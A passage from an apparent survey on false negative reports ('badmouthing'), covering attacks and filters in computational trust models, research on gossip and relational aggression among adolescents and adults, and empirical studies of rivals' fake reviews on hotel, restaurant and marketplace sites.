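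Zhang and colleagues then combined filters. The most successful combinations weighted each reporter, removed everyone with a weight below 0.5, even those who were only slightly suspect, and then applied a second filter to the remaining ratings. Putting the majority filter first failed because it removed honest ratings before the reporters were weighted. TRAVOS followed by the majority filter still failed against a camouflaged majority, because TRAVOS had given most of those attackers weights slightly above 0.5.

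The experiments favour the defenders in some ways. The experimenters chose 30% as the smaller share of attackers because trust models typically work best at that level. They also had every buyer deal with many sellers, which gives the experience-based methods more to compare. The cut-off of 0.5 is also the weight of a new account, so an honest newcomer could fall below it after a single disagreement.

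Zhang's 2012 thesis, which covers the same experiments, cites Jøsang and Golbeck's criticism that designers mostly test their own models in simple scenarios. The shared market avoids this problem for the majority filter and TRAVOS, which other researchers designed. But Jie Zhang, who helped build the market, had also helped design iCLUB and the personalised approach, and the same team created the combinations.

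### RepTrap: making honest reporters look dishonest

Many systems score reporters' credibility by how often they agree with the system's own verdict on a product or seller. An attacker can gain credibility by honestly rating things it has no stake in. *RepTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that also takes credibility away from honest reporters.

The attackers look for good items with few ratings and give them enough bad ratings to outnumber the honest ones. The system then classifies these items as bad. It counts the attackers as accurate and the honest reporters as inaccurate, and adjusts their weights accordingly. The attackers repeat this with other items, called traps, before attacking their real target.

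In a simplified example of how the advantage builds up, a reporter's weight is the beta score of its agreements and disagreements with the system's verdicts, so every reporter starts at 1/2. Cedar's operator has four accounts.

1. A little-known translator, Ash, has three good reports. The four accounts outvote them. Each attacker's weight rises to 2/3, and each honest client's falls to 1/3.
2. Another translator, Elm, has five good reports, three of them from the same clients. The honest reports now have a combined weight of 2, and the attackers have 2.67. The attackers win again, although they are outnumbered.
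3. Birch has eight good reports, from those five clients and three new ones. The honest reports weigh 2.92 and the four attackers weigh 3, so the system classes Birch as bad.

Without the traps, the operator would have needed nine accounts to outvote Birch's eight clients.

Sun and Liu's *Security of Online Reputation Systems* describes a case in which RepTrap needed 4 accounts and 18 false ratings to make the system misjudge an item, while attackers who only built up their own credibility needed 7 accounts and 25 false ratings. The paper also reports a simulation modelled on a real file-sharing network, with 1,000 honest users, 100 good files and 50 attacking accounts that tried to get the most popular file classed as low quality. Plain slander succeeded only in the first two days after publication, before many honest ratings had arrived. At a point where attackers who built up their own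 credibility succeeded 10% of the time, RepTrap succeeded 60%.

RepTrap works only if some good items have few ratings, as in most markets, the attackers know in detail how the system weights reporters, and the system bases those weights on its own verdicts. A client that checks reports against its own experience of Ash would see that the attackers had lied. According to Sun and Liu, defences such as majority filters and reporter weights strengthen RepTrap, while defences such as limits on the number of accounts and proof of a real transaction work against it.

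### Strategic cheating by sellers

Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen tested published trust models against dishonest sellers rather than dishonest reporters. Zhang's thesis summarises five of the tactics they studied. A seller can take payment for many orders and ship none of them before the first complaints arrive. It can build a good record on small sales and then cheat on a large one. It can return under a new name, exploit buyers who haven't yet found a reliable seller, or cheat everyone just before it leaves the market. In the tests, a cheating seller shipped nothing, and the buyer found out only after a delay. Combinations of these tactics defeated every model Kerr and Cohen examined.

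Complaints about such sellers are true, so the result doesn't measure badmouthing. But a reporter can use similar tactics, such as rating small jobs honestly and lying about an important one, or filing false complaints from an account it plans to abandon. Sun and Liu note that a seller who alternates between good and bad service uses the same approach as a reporter who alternates between honest and false ratings.

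Defences against the seller can also help the badmouther. One remedy for alternating service is to make a reputation slow to earn and quick to lose, but Sun and Liu classify this as strengthening slander. TrustGuard includes such a remedy. In one experiment, Srivatsa and colleagues gave recent ratings a weight of 0.2 and past ratings 0.8, then added 5% of any improvement or subtracted 20% of any decline. Suppose Birch has a past average of 0.95, and false complaints pull its recent average down to 0.45. The weighted average is 0.85, and a further penalty of 0.1 lowers Birch's score to 0.75. The bonus for an improvement of the same size would be only 0.025.

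### A filter from 2025

*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for networks of connected devices, such as sensors that buy location or weather data. A central server collects each device's rating of each provider and sorts the ratings into three bands: below 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.7, and above 0.7. It also keeps a precision score, initially 1, for each device on each provider.

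The server selects the band whose devices have the highest average precision, considering only bands that contain at least a third of the devices. It accepts every rating in that band. It accepts a rating from a neighbouring band only if the device that gave it has an average precision above 0.3, or above 0.7 for the far band. The server then moves each device's precision score for the provider halfway towards 1 if its rating was in the selected band, towards 0.5 if it was in a neighbouring band, and towards 0 if it was in the far band.

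The badmouthing test had 150 devices and five honest providers. Attackers made up 10% of the devices at first, and their share rose by ten percentage points every 800 seconds until it reached 60%. By the time attackers were in the majority, the server had reduced the precision scores of most of them. The researchers measured error as the average difference between a provider's computed score and its true quality. In most cases the new filter's error was similar to that of one of two earlier filters, while the other earlier filter did worse as the share of attackers grew. But with 10% attackers, the new filter's error was almost 60% higher than that of the better earlier filter. Ziauddin and colleagues attribute this to the new filter's design, which raises an honest provider's score slowly.

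An attacker with only one target can get past the filter. If a device rates one of five providers falsely and the other four accurately, its precision score falls towards 0 for the target but stays near 1 for the others. Its average remains about 0.8, which is above 0.7, so the server keeps accepting its false ratings. The test did not cover this case, because its attackers gave low ratings to all the honest providers.

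The simulation also assumed a server that everyone could trust and a simple measure of quality. Devices rated providers by how quickly data arrived, and an honest provider delivered 95% of its services on time. Honest clients could disagree far more about the quality of a translation than sensors could about a delay.

### Attacks designed by people

In all these simulations the attackers follow a preset strategy. Wang (2017), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Trust Systems*, argues that a filter's success against such a strategy is weak evidence, because a more damaging attack may exist and the chosen one may happen to suit one of the filters. Wang calculated which strategies leave the least information in the ratings, and found that the commonly studied attacks are far weaker. The analysis also favoured tracking each reporter individually over judging reporters in groups.

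Researchers have also asked people to invent attacks. In one competition described by Sun and Liu, contestants could use up to 50 accounts to raise the ratings of two televisions and lower those of two others, on a scale from 1 to 5. They submitted 252 valid attacks. Against the twenty strongest attacks on each method, a plain average was off by 1.01 points and the beta system with its majority filter by 1.02. A method that detected sudden changes in ratings and then gave suspicious users less weight was off by 0.26.

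A later version of that method also detects gradual changes by keeping a running total. Suppose Birch normally averages 4.5 stars and the system tolerates a drop of a quarter of a star. Each new rating adds 4.25 minus the rating to the total, which can't go below zero. If the total starts at zero, four one-star ratings bring it to 13, while a five-star rating lowers it by 0.75. Once the total passes a threshold, the system looks for groups with similar rating histories among the users who rated during the change. In a second competition, this version found 92% of the 20 attacking accounts, with 4% false alarms. The beta filter found 67%, with 57% false alarms.

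The method assumes that quality is stable. If Birch's work suddenly gets worse, its ratings change as they would under an attack, and the system has to use the raters' other ratings to separate angry customers from colluders. Sun also helped develop these detection methods, so Jøsang and Golbeck's criticism applies here too, although the contestants made the attacks less predictable.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *A Fuzzy Logic Based Reputation Model Against Unfair Ratings*, tested an earlier filter against 13,084 attacks from a competition in which contestants tried to lower one product's score. Each contestant controlled 20 accounts, and the honest data came from 300 users of a real website. The filter gives each user a personal estimate of every reporter's credibility. Without the filter, no attack moved the product's score by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. With it,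 every attack moved the score by at least 1 point for the worst-affected user, and nine moved it by almost 3.

The earlier filter had given low credibility to honest reporters who shared few rated products with that user. Some attackers had rated more of the same products and so received more weight. Liu and colleagues' filter kept the average error below 0.1 for 99.85% of the attacks. It did worse than the earlier filter on only five attacks, all of which used camouflage, meaning that the accounts rated other products fairly before they attacked the target.

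The competitions still treated the ratings collected from real websites as honest, because nobody could check them. Simulations avoid this problem by defining the true quality in advance. A marketplace doesn't know how good Birch really is, so it can't calculate a filter's error in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' market, every unfair rating is false, so the results don't cover a client that reports only Birch's real failures.

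All of these tests also use numerical ratings. Sun and Liu limited their work to ratings because false written reviews are much harder to detect, and they warned that a carefully written false review can mislead people more than a false rating can.

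## Studies of human gossip, including gossip and exclusion among adolescents

Gossip is talk about someone who is absent. Like a rating, it lets people judge someone they have never dealt with, but it comes in words, usually from someone they know. Researchers have studied its hostile uses most closely in schools, where pupils see each other every day and can't easily leave.

### Measuring relational aggression

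In 1995 the psychologists Nicki Crick and Jennifer Grotpeter published a measure of relational aggression. They asked 491 American children in third to sixth grade, roughly 8 to 12 years old, to name up to three classmates who fitted each of several descriptions. Some descriptions covered hitting and insults, while others covered harm through relationships, such as keeping someone out of a group of friends to get even, or threatening to stop liking a friend who wouldn't obey. A child's score depended on how many classmates named that child, compared with the rest of the class.

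Classmates notice behaviour that teachers miss, but their nominations are also reports about another child, so a child with an undeserved reputation for meanness would score as aggressive. Most of the children had not reached adolescence, so the study can't show how teenagers behave. It did start a large literature, and Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological Adaptations for Assessing Gossip Veracity*, refer to more than 60 studies on four continents that document relational aggression or closely related behaviour.

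### How a group settles on a judgement

The sociologist Donna Eder and her graduate student Janet Enke studied gossip as it happened. Education Week's *Busybodies Benefit From Trading Scuttlebutt* (1989) reports that Eder's team spent three years listening to lunch-table talk among 11 groups of pupils at a middle school in the American Midwest. Girls tended to talk about fashion and relationships, and boys about athletic ability, but both judged their schoolmates constantly. Eder argued that this talk helped pupils work out shared values, even though she disliked some of those values.

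In a 1991 paper on the recorded conversations, Eder and Enke found that the first reply to a negative remark mattered more than the remark itself. If a listener disagreed straight away, the conversation could still change direction. Once a listener had agreed, the others added their own criticism or kept quiet.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence about the target. Suppose one of five friends calls an absent classmate two-faced, another agrees, and the other three think better of her but say nothing. Someone who later hears that "the whole table" dislikes her will count five negative opinions when only two were voiced, and the second speaker may only have been polite. This misleads in the same way as collusion, though nobody planned it. However, the recordings can't show what the silent pupils thought, and a single school is a narrow basis for a general rule.

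The target of gossip often can't answer it because she doesn't know about it. Foster, in *Research on Gossip*, cites a 1972 study by Blumberg, who found that judgements passing through a social network tend not to reach the person they are about. Malamut and colleagues (2018), who collected early adolescents' descriptions of particular rumours, note that spreading a rumour also lets an aggressor avoid the consequences by staying hidden.

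Sometimes the target of gossip hears about it from a third person. *Instigating storytelling as social process* (Goodwin, 1982) describes a kind of dispute among urban Black preadolescent children in which one child tells another what someone said about her behind her back. The story gives the target an offence to act on, and she may then confront the speaker. She can reply to what was said, but she has to start from the storyteller's version of it.

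### Status and aggression in school networks

In *Status Struggles* (2011), Robert Faris and Diane Felmlee argue that teenagers are often aggressive to gain or keep status, and that aggression is generally not a reaction by pupils on the social margins. Their data came from 3,722 pupils in grades 8 to 10 at 19 public schools in North Carolina during the 2004–05 school year. They measured status by how central a pupil was in the school's friendship network, and aggression by how many schoolmates the pupil had victimised in the past three months.

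Pupils who rose in status generally became more aggressive afterwards, except near the very top. According to ScienceBlog's *Popular kids — but not the most popular — more likely to torment peers* (2011), aggression peaked at the 98th percentile of status. Pupils at that level victimised 28% more schoolmates than pupils at the bottom did, and 40% more than pupils at the very top did. Faris suggested that friends protect well-connected pupils from retaliation, while those at the very top have no need to attack anyone. He also acknowledged that the top pupils may have been less aggressive to begin with.

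Popular pupils are also common targets. UC Davis' *Bullying happens to popular teens, too* reports on a later study of about 4,000 pupils, in which the risk of being bullied rose with status and fell sharply only for roughly the top 5%.

*With Friends Like These* (Faris, Felmlee and McMillan, 2020) examines how close attackers were to their victims, using two surveys, about six months apart, of 5,526 pupils at 14 of these North Carolina schools. Each pupil named up to five close friends, up to five schoolmates who had been mean to them in the past three months, and up to five they had been mean to. The researchers told pupils to ignore friendly teasing, and recorded aggression between two pupils if either one reported it.

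Aggression was rare overall but much more common among friends. By the second survey, it had occurred in 1.8% of pairs who had been friends at the first, 0.6% of pairs who only had a friend in common, and 0.1% of more distant pairs. In a statistical model that accounted for earlier aggression, status, gender, race and school year, the odds of aggression were 3.1 times as high between friends, and 2.1 times as high between friends of friends, as between more distant pupils. Friendships that lasted the year were at least as prone to aggression as those that ended, so the aggression was not only the result of friends falling out.

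Pupils in similar network positions also attacked each other more. Two pupils have similar positions if they name many of the same pupils as friends and many of the same pupils name them. Similarity is measured as a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of friendships are identical. The odds of aggression were about 3.5 times as high at a correlation of 1 as at 0, whether or not the two pupils were friends. That is an extreme comparison, since only 18 of more than 2.9 million pairs matched perfectly. A more typical difference of 0.1 raised the odds by about 13%.

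Faris and colleagues explain both results by competition, because friends, and pupils with the same friends, want the same places in the same groups. They cite earlier work by Faris in which bullies were more likely to reach elite social circles by the end of high school if their victims were popular, socially close or aggressive themselves. Similarly, a rival seller profits from badmouthing only by picking up what the target loses. But Faris and colleagues also cite a study of 56 New Jersey middle schools in which conflict between friends did not raise status.

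Friends may also attack each other because they spend more time together. Friends who met outside school were no more likely to be aggressive than those who didn't, which counts against this explanation, but the survey didn't measure contact between pupils who weren't friends. It also combined hitting, insults, rumours and exclusion in one question, so the results don't show how much of the aggression was badmouthing.

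### How adults judge what they hear

Experiments with adults can separate the effect of gossip from the effect of the facts. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007), Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues had 14 groups of nine students play a game in which donors decided whether to give money to a partner who could never repay them directly. Donors could learn how generous the partner had been to others from a record of past decisions or from another player's comment.

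Bownds (2007), in *facts are no match for gossip*, quotes a press account of the results. Donors gave more often after reading a comment such as "generous player" and less often after "nasty miser". Most players wrote accurate comments. Yet comments influenced even donors who could see the record for themselves. Live Science's *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth* quotes the researchers' warning that gossip has "a strong manipulative potential" that cheaters could exploit.

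The donors may have been protecting their own reputations rather than simply believing the comments. A donor's reputation depended on how other players saw the gift, and a comment gave some indication of how they viewed the partner. Refusing money to someone with a bad name is safer than refusing it to someone with a good one, whatever their actual record. Under either explanation, a false comment would harm an honest player even though donors could see that player's record.

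Labelling gossip as doubtful may not protect its target much. In *People are strongly influenced by gossip even when it is explicitly untrustworthy*, Dolan (2019) reports on research which found that words such as "allegedly" did little to reduce the effect of negative information on how much people liked the target.

Hess and Hagen found that people believe gossip somewhat less when it comes from a competitor of the person it is about. In one of their four experiments, 151 German students read that one female colleague had accused another of shoplifting. Average belief on a ten-point scale was 5.76 when the story mentioned no rivalry and 4.86 when the two women were competing for a promotion. Women accounted for most of the drop, though the difference between women and men could have been due to chance.

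Another experiment tested how the number of witnesses affects belief in gossip. Readers imagined hearing that a colleague, Cathy, had flirted with the company president at a party. Average belief on a nine-point scale was 4.81 with one witness, 5.40 with two, 6.69 with three and 6.97 with four. Details that suggested an innocent explanation, such as Cathy being friendly with everyone, lowered belief slightly. With one witness, it fell from 5.09 to 4.71.

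A further experiment, with 99 participants, varied the connection between two sources. Linda, who was competing with Cathy for a promotion, said that she had seen Cathy flirting with their boss. A second employee then supported the story:

| What the second employee said | Average belief (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Linda had told them about it | 4.82 |
| They saw it too, and they were Linda's close friend | 5.55 |
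| They saw it too, with no stated link to Linda | 6.26 |

An apparently independent witness added 1.44 points compared with someone who only repeated Linda's words. This was more than the 0.9 points Frau Hauser lost because of rivalry, although the two experiments used different stories. A competitor who finds an ally with no visible connection to her may therefore regain all the credibility she loses because of her motive. The experimenters told readers how the witnesses were related, but listeners outside an experiment often have to guess.

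Simple repetition had a much smaller effect. Hess and Hagen asked 187 students to rate statements about celebrities, half of which the students had read earlier in the session. The familiar statements scored less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, and a few participants with little interest in the gossip accounted for the whole effect.

All four experiments measured belief in invented stories, mostly among students under 30. The stories had no true answer, so the results show which cues listeners use but not whether those cues help them judge correctly. *Gossip and Reputation in Social Dilemmas*, a handbook chapter, says that false gossip is less dangerous when several people gossip, but that depends on them not having coordinated their stories.

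### Lying when gossipers compete

Speakers can mislead without lying by choosing which true reports to pass on. Hess and Hagen cite an experiment by McAndrew and Milenkovic in which students were more willing to pass on bad news about strangers and powerful people, and good news about friends and relatives. Someone who hears only from such speakers gets a selection of true reports that favours the speakers' friends.

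Miguel Fonseca and Kim Peters (2018) tested whether people lie when they gossip. In their game, an investor sends money to an agent, who decides how much to return. The investor then writes a message about what the agent received and returned. In the next round, investors read a message about their new agent before deciding how much to send. The researchers varied who sent messages to whom, and checked whether people sent false messages without being prompted. They concluded that gossip doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to promote trust.

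In a later experiment with 320 players, the pair varied whether the gossipers competed with one another. A sizeable minority of messages were lies, and lies were twice as common under competition, but investors' trust did not measurably fall.

The gossipers were competing with the people who read their messages, whereas a seller who badmouths a rival is competing with the person described. A gossiper might therefore praise a dishonest agent to make a rival lose money, or criticise an honest one to keep the rival away. The experiment shows that competition makes people lie more, but it doesn't measure how often they lie to damage a competitor's reputation.

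Fear of discovery may restrain some people who gossip. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* notes that gossip takes little effort but still carries a risk for the speaker if the target finds out who was talking.

### What groups gain from negative gossip

Much gossip is accurate, and groups use it to protect themselves from people who exploit them. Economists study this with the public goods game. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and can put any number into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20 tokens. If one player keeps all 10 while the others contribute all of theirs, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15 each.

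The other three can warn the free rider's next group, which may then exclude the free rider. If the three remaining members contribute everything, they earn 20 each, while the free rider is left with 10. The free rider therefore gains 5 by keeping the tokens in one round but loses 10 by being excluded in the next. Without the warning, the free rider could earn 25 in every new group.

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) ran an experiment with 216 participants, who moved between groups, could send gossip about former members and in some cases could exclude someone. Participants readily gossiped, and those who received the gossip used it to exclude selfish players, which made contributing safer for everyone else. Players who had been excluded later contributed about as much as those who hadn't. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* reports that group earnings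 in this experiment shrank at first, but that gossip and exclusion together restored the collective good by the end of the game.

Gossip also compares well with punishment. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, let some participants send notes about group members to those members' future partners, and let some pay to reduce another member's earnings by three times the amount paid. Over four rounds, the option to gossip raised cooperation and earnings. The option to punish raised cooperation only in the last two rounds, and it lowered earnings. People who had been able to gossip were more trusting and trustworthy in a later game. In *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, participants were more generous when their partner could gossip, but not clearly more generous when their partner could reject their offer.

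A marketplace that suppressed every negative report would lose these benefits. But the experiments are weaker evidence about a marketplace full of rivals, because most of their gossipers had little to gain by lying. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer model in which gossip helped only when the gossipers meant to benefit others. Testori and colleagues also note that most experiments make gossip look good by comparing it with having no information about reputations.

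The public goods example also shows why a group may not notice a false report. If the three members exclude an honest player by mistake, they still earn 20 each, the same as they would have earned with that player. Only the excluded player loses, so the others have no reason to suspect the gossip.

### Which parts match a rating system

A false one-star rating of Birch is like a rumour in that it reaches people who didn't see the event. But a rumour can change with each telling, and its author can choose who hears it. Hess and Hagen quote a college student who said that another woman, who wanted her boyfriend, told him lies about her. A public rating stays as the reporter wrote it, and Birch can read it, so Birch is better placed to respond than most targets of gossip.

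A second bad rating is like a friend agreeing with gossip, but in the groups Eder and Enke studied, the second speaker had heard the first and was talking in front of friends. A marketplace can prevent that influence by hiding earlier ratings until a client has submitted its own. Other designs recreate the pressure to conform. The majority filter, for example, discards ratings that disagree with the rest, much as a group of friends leaves no room for a late objection.

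For Birch, exclusion means that clients stop hiring it or an operator removes it. The excluded players in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment could win back their place by contributing, but Birch can do the same only if some clients still give it work.

Competition for the same position carries over easily to reputation systems, because Birch and Cedar want the same clients, much as two pupils with the same friends want the same place in a group. Friendship between attacker and target does not carry over. Friends can betray secrets, and one may attack the other to gain control of the friendship. Faris and colleagues also found that pupils whose friends victimised them became more anxious and depressed over the year. Rating systems do not record these betrayals, motives or emotional effects.

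Rating systems also lack a protection that offices have, where one employee can't pose as several colleagues whom everybody knows. This matters because Hess and Hagen's readers believed four named colleagues far more than one. Where new accounts are free, Cedar's operator can open four and pose as four witnesses.

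## False bad reviews by rivals in human marketplaces

Hotels and restaurants can also pose as customers to review their rivals on any website that doesn't require proof of purchase. Researchers seldom catch them because they try to make their false reviews look like those of real customers. In February 2004, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed who had written its book reviews, and some of the reviewers were authors and publishers ballot stuffing for their own books.

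Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, explain why false reviews are hard to identify by reading them. Harshness is a poor clue because customers who had a very bad experience are especially likely to write. Wording is not much better. Researchers led by Myle Ott hired people to write false hotel reviews, which were vaguer than real ones about the building's layout. But the hired writers had never been to the hotels, and a competitor who had walked through the lobby could describe it well enough.

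Mayzlin and colleagues therefore checked whether low ratings were more common where a competitor had more to gain from them and could post them easily, rather than labeling individual reviews as false.

### Hotels with a competitor next door

In October 2011 they collected reviews of 2,931 hotels that had reviews on both TripAdvisor and Expedia, all in mid-sized and large US cities. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A false review on Expedia therefore cost the price of a room and left a credit card record.

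One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. TripAdvisor may attract harsher critics, which could explain the gap, so the researchers tested whether it was wider for hotels with a nearby competitor, defined as another hotel within half a kilometre. About three quarters of the hotels had one.

Suppose a hotel with no competitor nearby has 24% negative reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia, a gap of 9 points. Another hotel, next door to a competitor, has 27% and 16%, a gap of 11 points. False reviews by the competitor could explain the extra 2 points. Lower quality at the second hotel wouldn't, because it would lead to more negative reviews on both sites, and neither would harsher reviewers on TripAdvisor, because they would affect both hotels.

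The actual estimate was 1.9 points, after adjusting for each hotel's class, age, type of location and city. A second model took account of who the neighbour was. Adding up its estimates gives these figures for a hotel with one neighbour, compared with a hotel that has none:

| Neighbour within 0.5 km | Extra negative reviews on TripAdvisor (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain hotel, owner with several hotels | 0.4 |
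| Independent hotel, owner with several hotels | 2.2 |
| Chain hotel, small owner | 3.0 |
| Independent hotel, small owner | 4.7 |

The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, 30 of them negative. For such a hotel, 4.7 percentage points is about six extra negative reviews, which the researchers interpret as false ones.

In terms of the gain condition, an owner of many hotels risks a bigger penalty for the same gain, because a false review helps only one hotel while the penalty for being caught can fall on all of them. When an executive at one hotel in Ireland's Lynch Hotel Group solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel and also removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

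Mayzlin and colleagues put the same reasoning into a model of two competing hotels. A hotel that charges a price p puts effort e into false bad reviews of its competitor. Each unit of effort wins it 1/(2t) of the market, where t measures how strongly guests' own tastes tie them to one hotel or the other. The risk of exposure costs γe²/2, so each further unit costs about γe. The hotel stops when the two are equal:

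e = p/(2γt).

In the model, doubling the damage from exposure, γ, halves the badmouthing. Badmouthing rises when guests see the two hotels as more interchangeable (a lower t). Guests know how much badmouthing to expect and correct for it, so it doesn't change which hotel they choose. The hotels do it anyway, because if one stopped, guests would still correct for its attacks and would overrate its competitor.

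The main alternative explanation for the results is that the two sites' users have different tastes. TripAdvisor's users would then need a special dislike of hotels near small-owner hotels, which is unlikely because guests can rarely tell who owns a hotel. The neighbour effect was also smaller, at 1.2 points, without adjustments for visible differences between hotels. If hidden differences were producing the effect, those adjustments would probably have reduced it.

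Some other checks gave weaker support. When the researchers counted only one-star reviews, the effect of having any neighbour fell to about 1 point and could have been due to chance, although the type of neighbour still mattered. Some estimates also shrank when they replaced Expedia with another booking site, Orbitz. The method measures only differences between hotels, so it can't show how many false reviews TripAdvisor had in total.

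The study also estimated false praise. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. This result is less certain, because TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. Adjusting for the hotels' other characteristics cut the estimates by about half.

### Restaurants and Yelp's filter

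*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) took its labels for individual reviews from the review site Yelp, whose software filters out reviews it classes as suspicious. The software had filtered out about 16% of restaurant reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest, whether positive or negative.

Suspicious praise was more common when a restaurant had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and less common for chains. Suspicious criticism became more common when a restaurant faced more competition. The pattern was similar for the hotels.

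But Yelp doesn't know which reviews are false either, and its filter's mistakes could look like the effect of competition. Suppose a new restaurant opens across the street from an old one, and some diners try both and open Yelp accounts to say that the old one is worse. If the filter hides reviews from new accounts, a researcher who relies on it will count these honest reviews as badmouthing. The finding that filtered reviews are extreme may also be partly circular, if the software filters reviews for having extreme ratings.

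Luca and Zervas checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting operation. Those businesses were trying to buy reviews of themselves, so the check supports the findings on false praise more than those on false criticism. The hotel study gives better support for the findings on false criticism, since it found the same link with competition without using a filter.

The hotel study also shows that an obvious sign of a fake review, an account with no other reviews, can mislead. Nearly a quarter of TripAdvisor's reviews came from such accounts. Of these, 24% were negative, compared with 16% of all reviews, but the link between negative reviews and nearby competitors was statistically weaker among them than among all reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues suggest that skilled fakers may avoid single-use accounts, and that TripAdvisor may already have removed some of the negative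 reviews after hotels complained.

### Fear of retaliation on eBay

eBay once let any member comment on any other, but in 1999–2000 it stopped accepting feedback from people who had not traded with each other. From then on, a seller who wanted to badmouth a competitor had to buy something from it first, or find someone who had.

This didn't make the feedback accurate. Buyers and sellers rated each other, and the site published each rating at once, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Around 70% of traders left feedback. If they had decided independently, both sides would have left it in 49% of transactions, but both did so in 64%.

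The timing suggested retaliation. When both sides left negative feedback, the buyer had rated first in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day. The two ratings were also much more strongly correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35).

A seller had practical reasons to retaliate against a buyer who complained. Later buyers could see the retaliation in the seller's feedback history and might decide not to complain themselves. Retaliating also gave the seller something to bargain with, because eBay would withdraw both ratings if the two sides agreed. Buyers had a reputation worth protecting because many of them also sold. About 65% of the traders in one of the samples had done both.

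As a result, many complaints probably never appeared. Two thirds of users with any feedback had a perfect record, yet Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. A retaliatory rating of a buyer who paid on time is itself an unfairly negative report, though the seller gives it to silence critics rather than to win customers. The missing complaints also make badmouthing more effective, because one false complaint stands out when most users have a perfect record.

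One of the two remedies the researchers considered was to hide both ratings until both sides had submitted them or the deadline had passed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, switched to this system in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 over the 15 months before the switch to 0.21 over the 21 months after it. Average ratings did not change significantly, and programmers received fewer of them. The new system clearly reduced reciprocity, but it did not bring out many complaints that users had been withholding.

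eBay's Brazilian site, MercadoLivre, also hid ratings at first, and there 19% of buyers' feedback was neutral, negative or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on the US site. Some of that difference may reflect the Brazilian postal service or local habits, as Bolton and colleagues acknowledge.

The other remedy, which eBay adopted in 2007, kept the old ratings but let buyers add a detailed rating that sellers couldn't trace to them or answer with one of their own. Bolton and colleagues also tested the designs in laboratory auctions and found that limiting retaliation made feedback more accurate and increased trust and the efficiency of trade.

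These remedies protect anyone who files a complaint, honest or not. Under the old system, a seller who badmouthed a competitor from its own trading account risked a bad rating in return, and hidden ratings remove that risk. Determined attackers could use disposable accounts and risk little, so the old system deterred them less than it deterred honest buyers, who had records to lose.

### Recent counts and what they leave out

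By its own count, the review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). The 2025 removals were 11% of the 70 million reviews submitted. A Fortune article (2024) written from Trustpilot's perspective gives a figure of over 3.3 million for 2023.

The published totals don't separate false criticism from false praise, so they can't show how common badmouthing is. They also count only what Trustpilot caught, so the rise since 2023 could reflect more fakes, better detection or more honest reviews removed by mistake. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that software made 91% of the 2025 removals. Trustpilot has an interest in appearing vigilant, but in March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined it €4 million over the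 authenticity and representativeness of its reviews, a decision Trustpilot disputes and plans to appeal.

Trustpilot's 11% is not a reliable estimate for other sites. Google Maps, for example, has different users, rules and filters. It alone received over 1 billion reviews in 2025, according to Google's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026).

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, deals with false praise. Sellers on Amazon and businesses on Google Maps use Facebook groups and specialised websites to find people who will post five-star reviews in return for free products or commissions. Honest sellers lose customers as a result and feel pressure to buy reviews themselves. The size of this trade does not show how common badmouthing is.

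False reviews can now also reach shoppers who never visit a review site, through AI-generated answers that cite one. According to Business Quarter, research for Trustpilot examined 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands and found that they cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 forbids businesses to write or sell reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product. It also forbids them to pay for reviews on condition that they be positive or negative. The rule covers false criticism of a competitor as well as false praise, but it doesn't stop an unpaid customer from posting only true complaints. Since April 2025, Britain has also required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones.

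### Near rivals, cheap access and proof of purchase

The hotel and restaurant studies both link false criticism to nearby competition, but distance matters only because customers can substitute one nearby business for another. By contrast, Mayzlin and colleagues point out that someone who buys one book on a subject may well buy another, so an author may gain nothing by attacking a competing title. In the translation marketplace, Birch and Cedar are substitutes wherever their servers are. Neither the hotel study nor the restaurant study measured how many customers an attacker gained.

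Expedia required reviewers to spend money and leave a name on a card payment, while TripAdvisor required neither. Either requirement could have discouraged false reviews, and the hotel study can't separate their effects. The requirements also had a downside for honest users, because hotels had nearly three times as many reviews on TripAdvisor as on Expedia.

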